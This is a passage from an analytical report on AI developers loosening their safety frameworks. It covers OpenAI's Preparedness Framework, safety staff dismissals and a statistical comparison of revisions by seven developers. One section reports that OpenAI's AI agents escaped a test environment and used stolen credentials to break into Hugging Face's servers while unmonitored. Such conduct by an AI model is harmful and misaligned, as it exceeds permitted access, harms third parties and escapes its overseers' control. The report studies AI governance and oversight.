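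Adding the clause in 2025 counts as weakening, although using it later would not. In its August and September posts on Astra, OpenAI argued that its own safeguards were good enough and did not invoke the clause.

### The team behind the framework

Under the beta framework, the Preparedness team had to run evaluations, forecast new risks and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board. It was also supposed to coordinate with other teams, including Superalignment, which OpenAI disbanded five months later.

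The head of the Preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role the following spring. In April 2025 a spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, while the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. Version 2 of the framework, which appeared at about the same time, does not mention a Preparedness team.

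*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate subjects such as biological risk and hacking. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

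OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team. This matters because someone has to notice when several moderate risks add up to a serious one. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group might have one, but outsiders cannot tell whether either has enough staff to do the job properly.

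Even if OpenAI disbanded the team, as the Financial Times reported, it did not break version 2, because it had already removed the team from the text. The reorganisation would matter more as a sign that OpenAI might weaken its commitments later, but the public evidence does not show whether the team lost people, its leader or its independence.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

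The researchers disagreed. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

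Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher might break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. To judge the case, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share.

The effect on other staff may matter more than the loss of three people. Version 2 relies partly on employees to enforce it, because any of them can report a suspected violation or ask for a summary of test results. The researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

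Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had earlier dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had previously done so. It was unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Two disputed cases could make an employee hesitate to speak to an outsider, but they don't establish that OpenAI punishes dissent.

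In their letter, the three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire were starting work there. The arrangement includes rules for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. OpenAI therefore acted on the promise, though how much the assessors can do will depend on what they are allowed to see and publish.

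### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

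OpenAI slowed its research in several steps:

1. **After the breach,** it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring.
2. **On 7 August,** with Astra possibly Critical, it paused any work on the model that did not meet its new security rules. Its announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), added that Astra had not been involved in the breach.
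3. **Until 28 August,** it held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error.
4. **On 1 September,** it rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating, and concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

Only part of this is evidence that OpenAI followed its framework. The company would probably have paused some training after the breach even without the framework. The slowdown on Astra is better evidence, because the framework required stronger safeguards during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model because of hacking risks.

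OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", in addition to the 20% overhead for monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company did not plan to pass the monitoring costs directly to customers. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate cyberdefence work.

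The 20% for monitoring is a share of only the computing power used to run the monitored models, which is much less than the total the Superalignment pledge was based on. But OpenAI secured it more reliably by making monitoring a condition of certain training runs, so researchers who want to carry out those runs have to accept the extra computing it requires. The Superalignment team depended on managers to give it computing power that other teams could use. Other developers could write similar conditions into their own commitments.

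It is less clear whether OpenAI followed version 2 exactly. The company had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In practice, it paused some work and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Read strictly, the commitment required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had defined the standard. OpenAI could reply that it was defining the standard through the new controls, which would make a partial pause enough.

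Version 2 also doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that OpenAI promised only to "sufficiently minimize" risk, which could describe any level of protection. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past this layer of protection. OpenAI has other layers, including monitoring, and it alone decided that together they were sufficient.

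Fit theory on its own would not have predicted that OpenAI would accept these burdens. The cheapest-repair rule explains the decision more easily. After the breach, another failure would have been very damaging, so pretending to follow the framework or dropping it had become riskier. Following it meant weeks of delay, far less than the pause of perhaps several years that Anthropic feared. But this explanation was made after the event, and nobody estimated the burden of each option beforehand.

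### Who can enforce a promise

Under version 2, Altman or someone he chooses makes the final decisions about releases and provides the resources for safeguards. OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it. They also decide on revisions to the framework after the group makes a recommendation. The board can reverse their decisions, so its independence matters.

That independence has been in doubt since 2023, when OpenAI's for-profit company was a subsidiary of a nonprofit. Silicon UK noted that Microsoft had invested heavily but had no direct say in OpenAI's governance. But formal control mattered little, and three directors who had focused on safety lost their seats after Altman's return.

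In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic, with the nonprofit still in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after OpenAI made safety commitments, including one that lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee stop the release of a model. OpenAI can't rewrite commitments to state officials as easily as its own framework, but the committee's members still have to be willing to use this power.

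State officials may have less power over the Preparedness Framework itself, because in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California and EU law. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, which sometimes goes further than those laws require. A promise that appears only there, such as halting development at Critical, may therefore be harder for California to enforce. But OpenAI also wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, so a regulator could argue that both count.

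### The promised rewrite

By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the rewrite it had promised in August, so version 2 was still in force and outsiders could not tell what the rewrite would change. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before it had done so.

OpenAI described its new practices elsewhere in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI trains its models without internet access and has a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These practices are specific enough to check, but until OpenAI includes them in a framework, it can abandon them without revising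 one.

OpenAI may be moving towards commitments that depend on its rivals. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that OpenAI has called for common thresholds that developers would pass only after showing that their safeguards work. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone falls behind. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause, so OpenAI's commitment to halt development at Critical deserves the closest attention.

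The rewrite makes it possible to test fit theory on an outcome nobody knows yet. The test is to forecast whether OpenAI will, by 5 December 2027, publish a framework that weakens, removes or relocates its commitment to halt development at the Critical level. The table shows scores for that commitment as of 5 December 2026, using the twelve-item method. Another scorer could reasonably disagree with several of them.

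| | OpenAI's situation | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Sells mainly its newest models (2), needs outside capital (2), has close rivals (2), attracted some staff through its safety work but lost many of them (1) | 1.75 |
| Structure | Leaders decide on releases but the board can reverse them (1), the head of safety's own reporting line is unclear (0 or 2), leaders can revise the framework unless the board objects (1), nobody outside has to agree (2) | 1.0 or 1.5 |
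| Resourcing | Computing power for monitoring is in place (0), some training still fell short of the new security rules in September (1), staff and test time are unclear (0 or 2 each) | 1.0 or 2.0 |

The misfit score is between 1.30 and 1.76. One timing signal is clearly present, because Astra has crossed a threshold. A second is present if the Preparedness team lost its independence. With the constants guessed earlier, the chance of erosion is between 45% and 68%, or between 56% and 73% if only the highest group score is used.

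Much of the range comes from not knowing how many people work on the safeguards or how long they have to test them. OpenAI could easily disclose both figures. The formula also leaves out OpenAI's existing promise of a revision, which probably makes every kind of change more likely.

The simpler forecast also suggests that OpenAI will weaken the commitment, because nobody outside the company has to approve a change and it reportedly failed to keep its computing pledge. If OpenAI does weaken the commitment, both methods will have been right about the direction, so this case alone will not show whether the misfit score was worth the extra work.

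## How well misfit matches the recorded revisions

OpenAI's promised rewrite is still to come, but Zhu's record of what happened to each commitment in twelve revisions by seven developers already allows a rougher test of fit theory. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend most on selling AI models, weakened the largest shares of the commitments they changed. Fit theory predicts this, but so do other explanations, and seven developers are too few to distinguish between them.

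### How Zhu counted the changes

Seven of the twelve developers with a safety framework had published more than one version when Zhu collected the documents: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu traced 12 of their 19 labelled revisions.

Zhu compared the versions one commitment at a time. Microsoft's first framework, for example, committed the company to discussing every six months how the framework might need to improve. In the February 2026 version, the interval is "at least every twelve months". Both versions use the word "will", but the newer one requires the discussion half as often, so Zhu coded the commitment as weakened. Other commitments were coded as retained, strengthened, removed or relocated to another document, and those with no counterpart in the older version were coded as additions. The comparison produced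 710 entries.

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. Zhu counted 54 mixed changes as weakened, though they made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without them, the share is 70%.

Developers' accounts of their revisions omitted or only partly described 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. They left out 33% and 30% altogether, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the gap comes from changes that the accounts mention only in part. Developers apparently tend to name the subject of a weakened commitment without saying that the commitment is weaker. For instance, Microsoft's changelog describes the longer interval as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

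Developers that write more about a revision do not necessarily identify a larger share of its changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and fully identified 28 of 86 changes, including additions. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in 358 words and fully identified 14 of 27.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, coded all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and sampled 45 of the rest, changing one. Zhu also re-examined the 249 entries on which any of Claude's three repeat runs disagreed with the earlier codes. Two other versions of Claude coded a sample of fifty entries. By their codes, 78% and 77% of changes weakened commitments, compared with 85% by Zhu's. A different coder might therefore change a figure by several points, but probably would not overturn the finding that most changes weaken commitments.

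However, Claude was judging its own maker, Anthropic, and Anthropic's rivals. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since Anthropic has the second-highest weakening share, but a second human coder or another company's model would be a better check.

### The ranking by developer

Zhu gives a weakening share for each revision. The table adds up the counts for each developer, a calculation that is new here.

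| Developer | Revisions traced | Existing commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 30 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 103 | 88% |
| Naver | 1 | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| xAI | 4 | 66 | 43 | 65% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 39 | 23 | 59% |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 11 | 46% |

Zhu's tables differ by one change for Google DeepMind, which could lower its share to 58% but would not alter its place.

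A single coding change could alter the middle of the ranking. If Zhu had coded one of Microsoft's nine weakened commitments as strengthened, Microsoft would have fallen below xAI. The top two places are more secure, because Anthropic would have dropped to third only if 18 of its 103 cases had been coded the other way.

### What the other five developers changed

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Version 2.0 of its framework set a threshold for models that could make, or had made, AI progress substantially faster, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds in version 3.0. A model now reaches this threshold only if it has already had this effect, and the comparison is only with "historical rates". Google therefore no longer has to act on the ability alone, and outsiders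 have no figure to check.

Version 3.1, published in April 2026, mostly strengthened the framework. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes new thresholds that require some assessment and safeguards before a risk becomes critical, and a higher security standard for models that people could misuse, with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

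Meta also earns its money mainly from advertising, and uses its models in products such as Facebook and WhatsApp. Its first framework set "Stop" as the measure for a model at the critical level of risk and "Do not release" for one at the high level. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, these became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The old rule for the high level already required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, so that change is smaller than it looks. Meta also made the critical level easier to reach. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it also counts if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one.

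Meta listed all these changes in its changelog, but its announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), left out the two weaker measures and called the new framework "more rigorous".

Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and has access to OpenAI's technology, so it relies less on its own models. Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, had aimed to evaluate its AI systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. In 2026 it replaced this rule with criteria based on a system's context, use and impact.

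xAI is harder to classify. It began as a model developer, but in 2025 it merged with the social network X, which sells advertising. By July 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, SpaceXAI, the company xAI is now part of, was selling Anthropic and Google about $26 billion a year of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Until June 2026, xAI's framework contained a figure for honesty: a model could be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on a test called MASK. The new version refers instead to acceptance criteria for each risk and gives no number. xAI has not published an account of any of its four revisions.

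### A rough test of the first prediction

The first prediction was that developers with the largest misfit would weaken their commitments most. A full test would need a misfit score for each developer from before each revision. We instead use a much coarser proxy, whether the company depends on selling frontier models (the most capable ones available). A delayed release should cost such a company more, relative to its size, than it would cost a company with large profits from something else.

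OpenAI and Anthropic clearly depend on these sales, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver do not. If xAI does not either, the two dependent developers take the top two places in the ranking. There are 21 possible pairs among seven developers, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

If xAI also counts as dependent, the three dependent developers are first, second and fifth. Their ranks add up to 8. Of the 35 possible groups of three, four have ranks that add up to 8 or less:

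- first, second and third
- first, second and fourth
- first, second and fifth
- first, third and fourth

The chance of ranks this high is therefore 4 in 35, or about 11%.

OpenAI and Anthropic together weakened, removed or relocated 133 of the 149 commitments they changed (89%), compared with 97 of 157 (62%) for the other five developers. But dependence cannot explain why developers with other businesses also weakened most of what they changed. A forecaster who knew nothing about misfit and guessed that each developer would weaken more commitments than it strengthened would have been right about six of the seven.

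The proxy also covers only part of strategy. Alphabet does not need to sell models to pay its bills, but its managers may believe that a rival's model could replace its search engine. They could then feel as much pressure to release as managers at OpenAI. The proxy also omits staffing, test time and the power to stop a release.

### Why the grouping should have come first

The proxy was chosen when it was already known that OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened their frameworks heavily. The 1 in 21 figure would have been decent evidence if somebody had named the two companies beforehand.

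OpenAI and Anthropic have much else in common. They published their frameworks first, in 2023, they are both public benefit corporations, and their frameworks are the most detailed. Any of these features would pick out the same two companies with the same 1-in-21 chance. Suppose an analyst tries ten unrelated features, each of which picks out two of the seven developers. The chance that at least one feature matches the top two is:

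1 − (20/21)¹⁰ = 39%

The analyst could then publish the feature that matched and forget about the other nine, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone.

The choice of measure creates the same problem. The weakening share ignores additions. If we instead divide the number of weakened, removed or relocated commitments by all material changes, including additions, xAI rises from fifth to third. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI then take the top three places, which would happen by chance 1 time in 35, or about 3%. Depending on how we classify xAI and whether we count additions, the same revisions give a probability of 3%, 5% or 11%. Each combination is defensible, so the analyst has to choose one before seeing the results.

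### Detailed frameworks have more to lose

Even random edits would tend to weaken a firm, detailed framework more than a vague one, because the firm one contains more that can be weakened. The wording of a commitment that begins "we must" cannot become any firmer, though the developer could still widen its scope, while a commitment that begins "we may" has little left to weaken.

Stelling and colleagues provide a way to check this, because they gave higher scores to firm and detailed commitments. The twelve developers scored between 8% and 34%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%.

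The next table sets the scores beside two alternative measures of erosion, calculated from Zhu's counts. The developers are in order of weakening share.

| Developer | Eroded, out of all existing commitments | Eroded, out of all changes including additions | Framework score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 73% | 71% | 33% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 73% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Naver | 65% | 46% | 10% | 18% |
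| Microsoft | 23% | 43% | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 49% | 16% | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 32% | 39% | 20% | 12% |
| Meta | 22% | 14% | 21% | 15% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have the two most detailed frameworks, so detail explains the top of the ranking as well as dependence does, but it explains the lower ranks less well. Naver has the lowest framework score of the seven but the third-highest weakening share, while Meta has the third-highest score and the lowest share. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.29, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

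More surprisingly, developers that described stronger governance tended to weaken a larger share of what they changed. The governance score, which covers areas such as decision-making, audits and board oversight, has a rank correlation of 0.89 with the weakening share. If the score had been chosen in advance, the chance of a match this close would be about 1 in 160. The result is less remarkable here because governance is the best match among five scores, the overall score and its four parts.

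This is awkward for fit theory, because the twelve-item method treats good governance as a reason to expect less erosion. Ranking these developers on governance alone would have got the order almost exactly backwards. One explanation is that the score measures what a framework describes, and a developer that describes many committees and reports has many details to cut. Consistent with this, governance commitments accounted for more of the changes in Zhu's study than any other category. The comparison is also not a fair test, because Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework after its revision. But the result supports the suspicion, raised by Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, that strong formal governance may do little to protect a particular promise.

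The share of all existing commitments that eroded matches the prediction's wording more closely, and it also ranks OpenAI and Anthropic first. However, it depends on how often a developer publishes revisions. Anthropic's figure of 73% covers two large revisions. Zhu separately examined the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, in which Anthropic weakened four of 60 existing commitments and left the other 56 unchanged. Including this revision lowers the figure to 53%, because the unchanged commitments are added to the total, while the weakening share stays at 88%. The weakening share is therefore safer for comparing developers that revise at different rates.

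The five developers that had not yet revised their frameworks could help to separate the effects of dependence and detail. Cohere and Magic are start-ups that develop AI models, while Amazon, NVIDIA and the Emirati technology group G42 have large businesses outside model development. If dependence matters most, Cohere and Magic should have the highest weakening shares when they revise. If detail matters most, they should have the lowest, because their frameworks scored only 8% and 11%. Unlike the comparison with recorded revisions, this test would use predictions made in advance. But with five developers, a given pair would take the top two places by chance 1 time in 10, so the result would be suggestive at best.

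### What the count leaves out

Meta's share looks low partly because its revision strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. The 57 commitments it added do not affect the share. They include reports on each major release, a published description of how its models should behave, and protection for employees who report violations. The framework now also covers the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. A reader might reasonably think the framework improved as a whole, but these additions do not restore the old promise to stop.

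The count leaves out some changes because the developer did not publish a new version. Meta originally applied its framework to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. In March 2025 it replaced the file without changing the version number and removed the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best. In the changelog for version 2, Meta used the edited wording, describing the old definition as covering models that "exceed" the most advanced ones. The new definition is broader, but anyone relying on the changelog would not know that Meta had earlier narrowed the old one.

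Developers can also act worse or better than their written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The weakening share does not include that failure. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. If Google's framework did not require this, Google went beyond it, as Anthropic may have done with its own framework when it delayed a training run.

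### Why one developer's share can halve

Google DeepMind's weakening share fell from 74% in its September 2025 revision to 38% in the next one, in April 2026. xAI's was 63%, 25% and 71% in its last three revisions, although the 25% rests on only four changes. Alphabet was an advertising company at the time of both Google revisions, so dependence on model sales cannot explain Google's change of direction.

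The pooled shares are therefore less stable than they look in the ranking. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver each have only one traced revision. If OpenAI's next revision differs from its last as much as Google's did, OpenAI could fall from the top of the table to the middle.

A useful misfit score would need to include things that change within months, such as staff, test time and reporting lines. For example, Darth Sahara (2026) wrote in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian news report, that about 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models would move in September from DeepMind to the part of Google that deals with public policy and governments.

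Misfit may fall if the specialists find it easier to criticise a model when they do not work for the people who built it, or rise if they lose access to the researchers and computing power they need. Before Google publishes version 4, scorers should find out which has happened.

### Whether costly and specific commitments went first

Zhu noticed that developers often removed the numbers from thresholds and triggers. Google removed the doubling of AI progress, xAI the honesty figure, and Naver both the three-month interval and the sixfold increase. Anthropic dropped a rule that a fourfold increase in effective computing power would trigger a full assessment, and did not mention this in its announcement. These removals fit the prediction that developers drop specific commitments first.

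But a missing number is also the easiest change for a coder to spot. A commitment to "appropriate testing" contains no number, so it may look stable even if the developer tests less every year. We would also need to know how many specific commitments survived, which we can't learn from a list of the ones that developers dropped.

The evidence on cost is weaker. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and Meta dropped its commitment to stop, both of which could have been very expensive, but Microsoft's twice-yearly discussion can hardly have taken more than a few people's time. In Zhu's study, changes to governance commitments, many of which are cheap, outnumbered changes to security commitments by 86 to 34. These counts include additions and don't show how many commitments of each kind existed, so they can't establish whether companies are more likely to drop expensive commitments.

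Zhu's published data would allow a better test. The revisions covered 536 existing commitments, counting a commitment again each time its framework changed, and 230 eroded. People who had not seen the newer versions could estimate what each commitment would cost to keep. If 60 of the 100 they rated most expensive had eroded, compared with 170 of the other 436 (39%), that would support the prediction. If both rates were close to the overall 43%, cost would not help predict which commitments erode. The same people could also rate how specific each commitment was, so that a costly promise with a number in it would not count as evidence for both halves of the prediction.

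The prediction was also that developers would revise specific commitments openly, because such commitments are hard to break unnoticed. The evidence slightly supports this. Of the changes to commitments about what follows a test result, such as a promise to stop, 53% were not fully identified in developers' accounts, compared with 78% of changes to governance. Zhu did not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

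### Whether commitments went just before they would bind

The prediction on timing was that developers would drop a commitment when new evidence suggested they would soon have to act on it. Anthropic's revisions in May 2025 and February 2026 partly fit this pattern.

At xAI, the change came later than predicted. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The written policy therefore changed after the practice did, as at the liberal arts colleges. However, the framework was still only a draft when xAI released the model.

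Meta published version 2, which changed its rules on release, together with a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. The timing suggests that the rule change and the model's release may be connected. Whether the old rule would have restricted the release depends on how dangerous Muse Spark was without safeguards. In its announcement, Meta reported that the safeguards were strong and that the model lacked the autonomy to pose loss-of-control risks, but gave no overall risk level for the model without safeguards.

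Other revisions do not match this pattern. Microsoft's six-monthly discussion and Naver's quarterly evaluations were already due at regular intervals, so no approaching threshold prompted the change. Perhaps the companies had found the intervals inconvenient. That would be closer to Donaldson's original cycle, in which an organisation changes after misfit has caused it problems.

Developers release models so often that a revision can also follow a warning by coincidence. Suppose a developer reports a warning about a new model every four months, and we count any revision in the two months after a warning as a match. Half of all possible dates would qualify, so we would expect half of the revisions to match even if the warnings had no influence. A fair test would fix the length of the window in advance and compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance.

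### Growth, slack and falling behind

OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have been growing when they loosened their frameworks. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it removed its commitment to pause. OpenAI gave its ability to release better models more often as one reason for version 2 of its framework. Neither fact measures revenue, but there is no sign that poor results had forced either company to cut costs.

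This counts against the version of Donaldson's cycle in which performance has to fall first, and so does the record of the developers that were struggling. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, described the frontier as increasingly a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. It judged that Google had faded, that Microsoft had lost an early lead, and that Meta's Muse Spark was arguably a step backwards compared with its rivals. These are one newsletter's opinions. In April 2026, Google and Meta both strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. If falling behind made developers loosen their commitments, both should have weakened theirs a great deal.

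The cheapest-repair rule explains this better. A company whose models are in great demand loses more from each week of delay. A leading developer is also likely to reach a dangerous capability first, so its commitments are closer to taking effect. Meta could keep a strict threshold for longer if its models were further from crossing it. For OpenAI and Anthropic, being a leader and depending on model sales both predict the same outcome, so we cannot tell from this record which matters more.

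The role of slack is similarly hard to isolate. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could all easily afford more testing, and all three have weakening shares below the overall 75%. That might be because spare money helps companies keep their commitments, or because these companies do not need to sell models. Naver also has other businesses, but its 73% is based on only 15 changes, so it does little to settle the question.

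To separate the effects of depending on model sales and being short of money, we would need a developer that depends on sales but has plenty of spare money. Anthropic has been close to that position since its flotation raised $81 billion in November. If its next large revision has a much lower weakening share than the last one, spare money would look more important. If the share is again around 90%, spare money alone probably does little to protect commitments.

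## Other explanations for the same revisions

A developer might loosen its safety framework even if its strategy, structure and resources suited one another. Rivals could leave it little choice, or experience could show that the old rules did not work. Its staff might grow used to cutting corners, or new leaders might hold different views. Strict developers might fall behind, so only looser ones remain at the frontier. Each of these explanations fits some of the recorded revisions, so misfit is a useful explanation only if it predicts something the others do not.

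### Competition between developers

Suppose two developers split a $100 million market equally and each tests its models for four weeks. If one cuts its tests to a week, it releases first and takes $70 million. The other then has the same reason to cut, and once it does, both are back at $50 million with three weeks less testing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats this race to the bottom as a collective-action problem, in which all developers would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Developers could agree to test for the same length of time, but antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action may deter developers from making such an agreement.

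If competition is the whole explanation, developers under similar pressure should loosen their commitments at about the same time, or soon after a rival does. How many testers they employ and who can stop a release should make no difference, whereas fit theory predicts that both matter.

The clauses that tie safeguards to rivals' conduct can be used to test directly whether competition explains the revisions. Anthropic widened its clause on 15 October 2024. OpenAI added one on 15 April 2025, and Google DeepMind followed on 22 September 2025 with a provision that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to the risk from competitors' models. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic put its "Commitments Related to Competitors" in a separate appendix. Three leading developers with different owners, boards and sources of income therefore made similar changes within about 16 months, which is roughly what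 one would expect if competition were driving the revisions.

The dates do not show that the companies copied one another. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in February 2025, almost four months after Anthropic's change, and did not include such a provision. Anthropic's original clause dates from September 2023, when no other developer had a framework, so Anthropic was anticipating pressure from rivals rather than reacting to a change in their rules.

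GovAI worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to loosen their own commitments, so the revisions that followed it provide a second check. According to Zhu's counts, developers other than Anthropic had weakened, removed or relocated 75 of the 100 existing commitments they changed before that revision. In the next four revisions, by Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver, the figure was 52 of 89, or 58%, so there was no general rush to loosen. Meta dropped its promise to stop at the critical level of risk six weeks after Anthropic's revision, but it may have drafted that change before it saw Anthropic's.

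Statements by people at Anthropic support the competition explanation more strongly than the dates do. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Competition can also make developers more careful. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

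Competition alone does not explain well why a company would hold back when its rivals have not. Anthropic did so in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. There was no sign that pressure from rivals had eased since February.

### Learning from experience

Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy by writing that it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. If developers revise their frameworks because they learn, we would expect them to replace vague or unworkable commitments with better ones. We would also expect them to keep a burdensome commitment that works, whereas under the cheapest-repair rule it would be among the first to go.

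OpenAI's change to its threshold for Critical hacking ability is a good example of learning. Testers could hardly show that a model can exploit flaws across all software projects, so the old wording was close to unusable. The new wording is easier to test, and it later slowed OpenAI's own work on Astra.

Anthropic's roadmap is a more doubtful example. In its old policy, Anthropic promised strong future protections but never clearly defined them. The roadmap's goal of finding gaps in the company's weapons filters is easier to check, but it is also much less ambitious, and Anthropic judged the result itself.

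Developers also added 173 commitments with no earlier counterpart. Learning would explain these additions better than misfit would, because new commitments take staff and time. This would not hold if most of them required little of either.

Much of the rest of Zhu's record is hard to explain as learning. Developers who were honestly correcting their rules should have tightened some as well as loosened others, but they strengthened only 76 of the 306 existing commitments they materially changed. Google removed the doubling of AI progress from its threshold without replacing it with another figure. If Google had learned from experience that a doubling was the wrong measure, we would expect it to have chosen a better one. Microsoft's promise to discuss its framework every six months was also not obviously unworkable.

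### Normalisation of deviance

In the years before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers repeatedly found erosion in the seals of its booster rockets. Each safe flight made the damage look more acceptable, until anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They face pressure to release, and they may take a run of safe releases as proof that their methods work. Warnings can also get lost between departments, and the outsiders who should check the work may come to depend on the company. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

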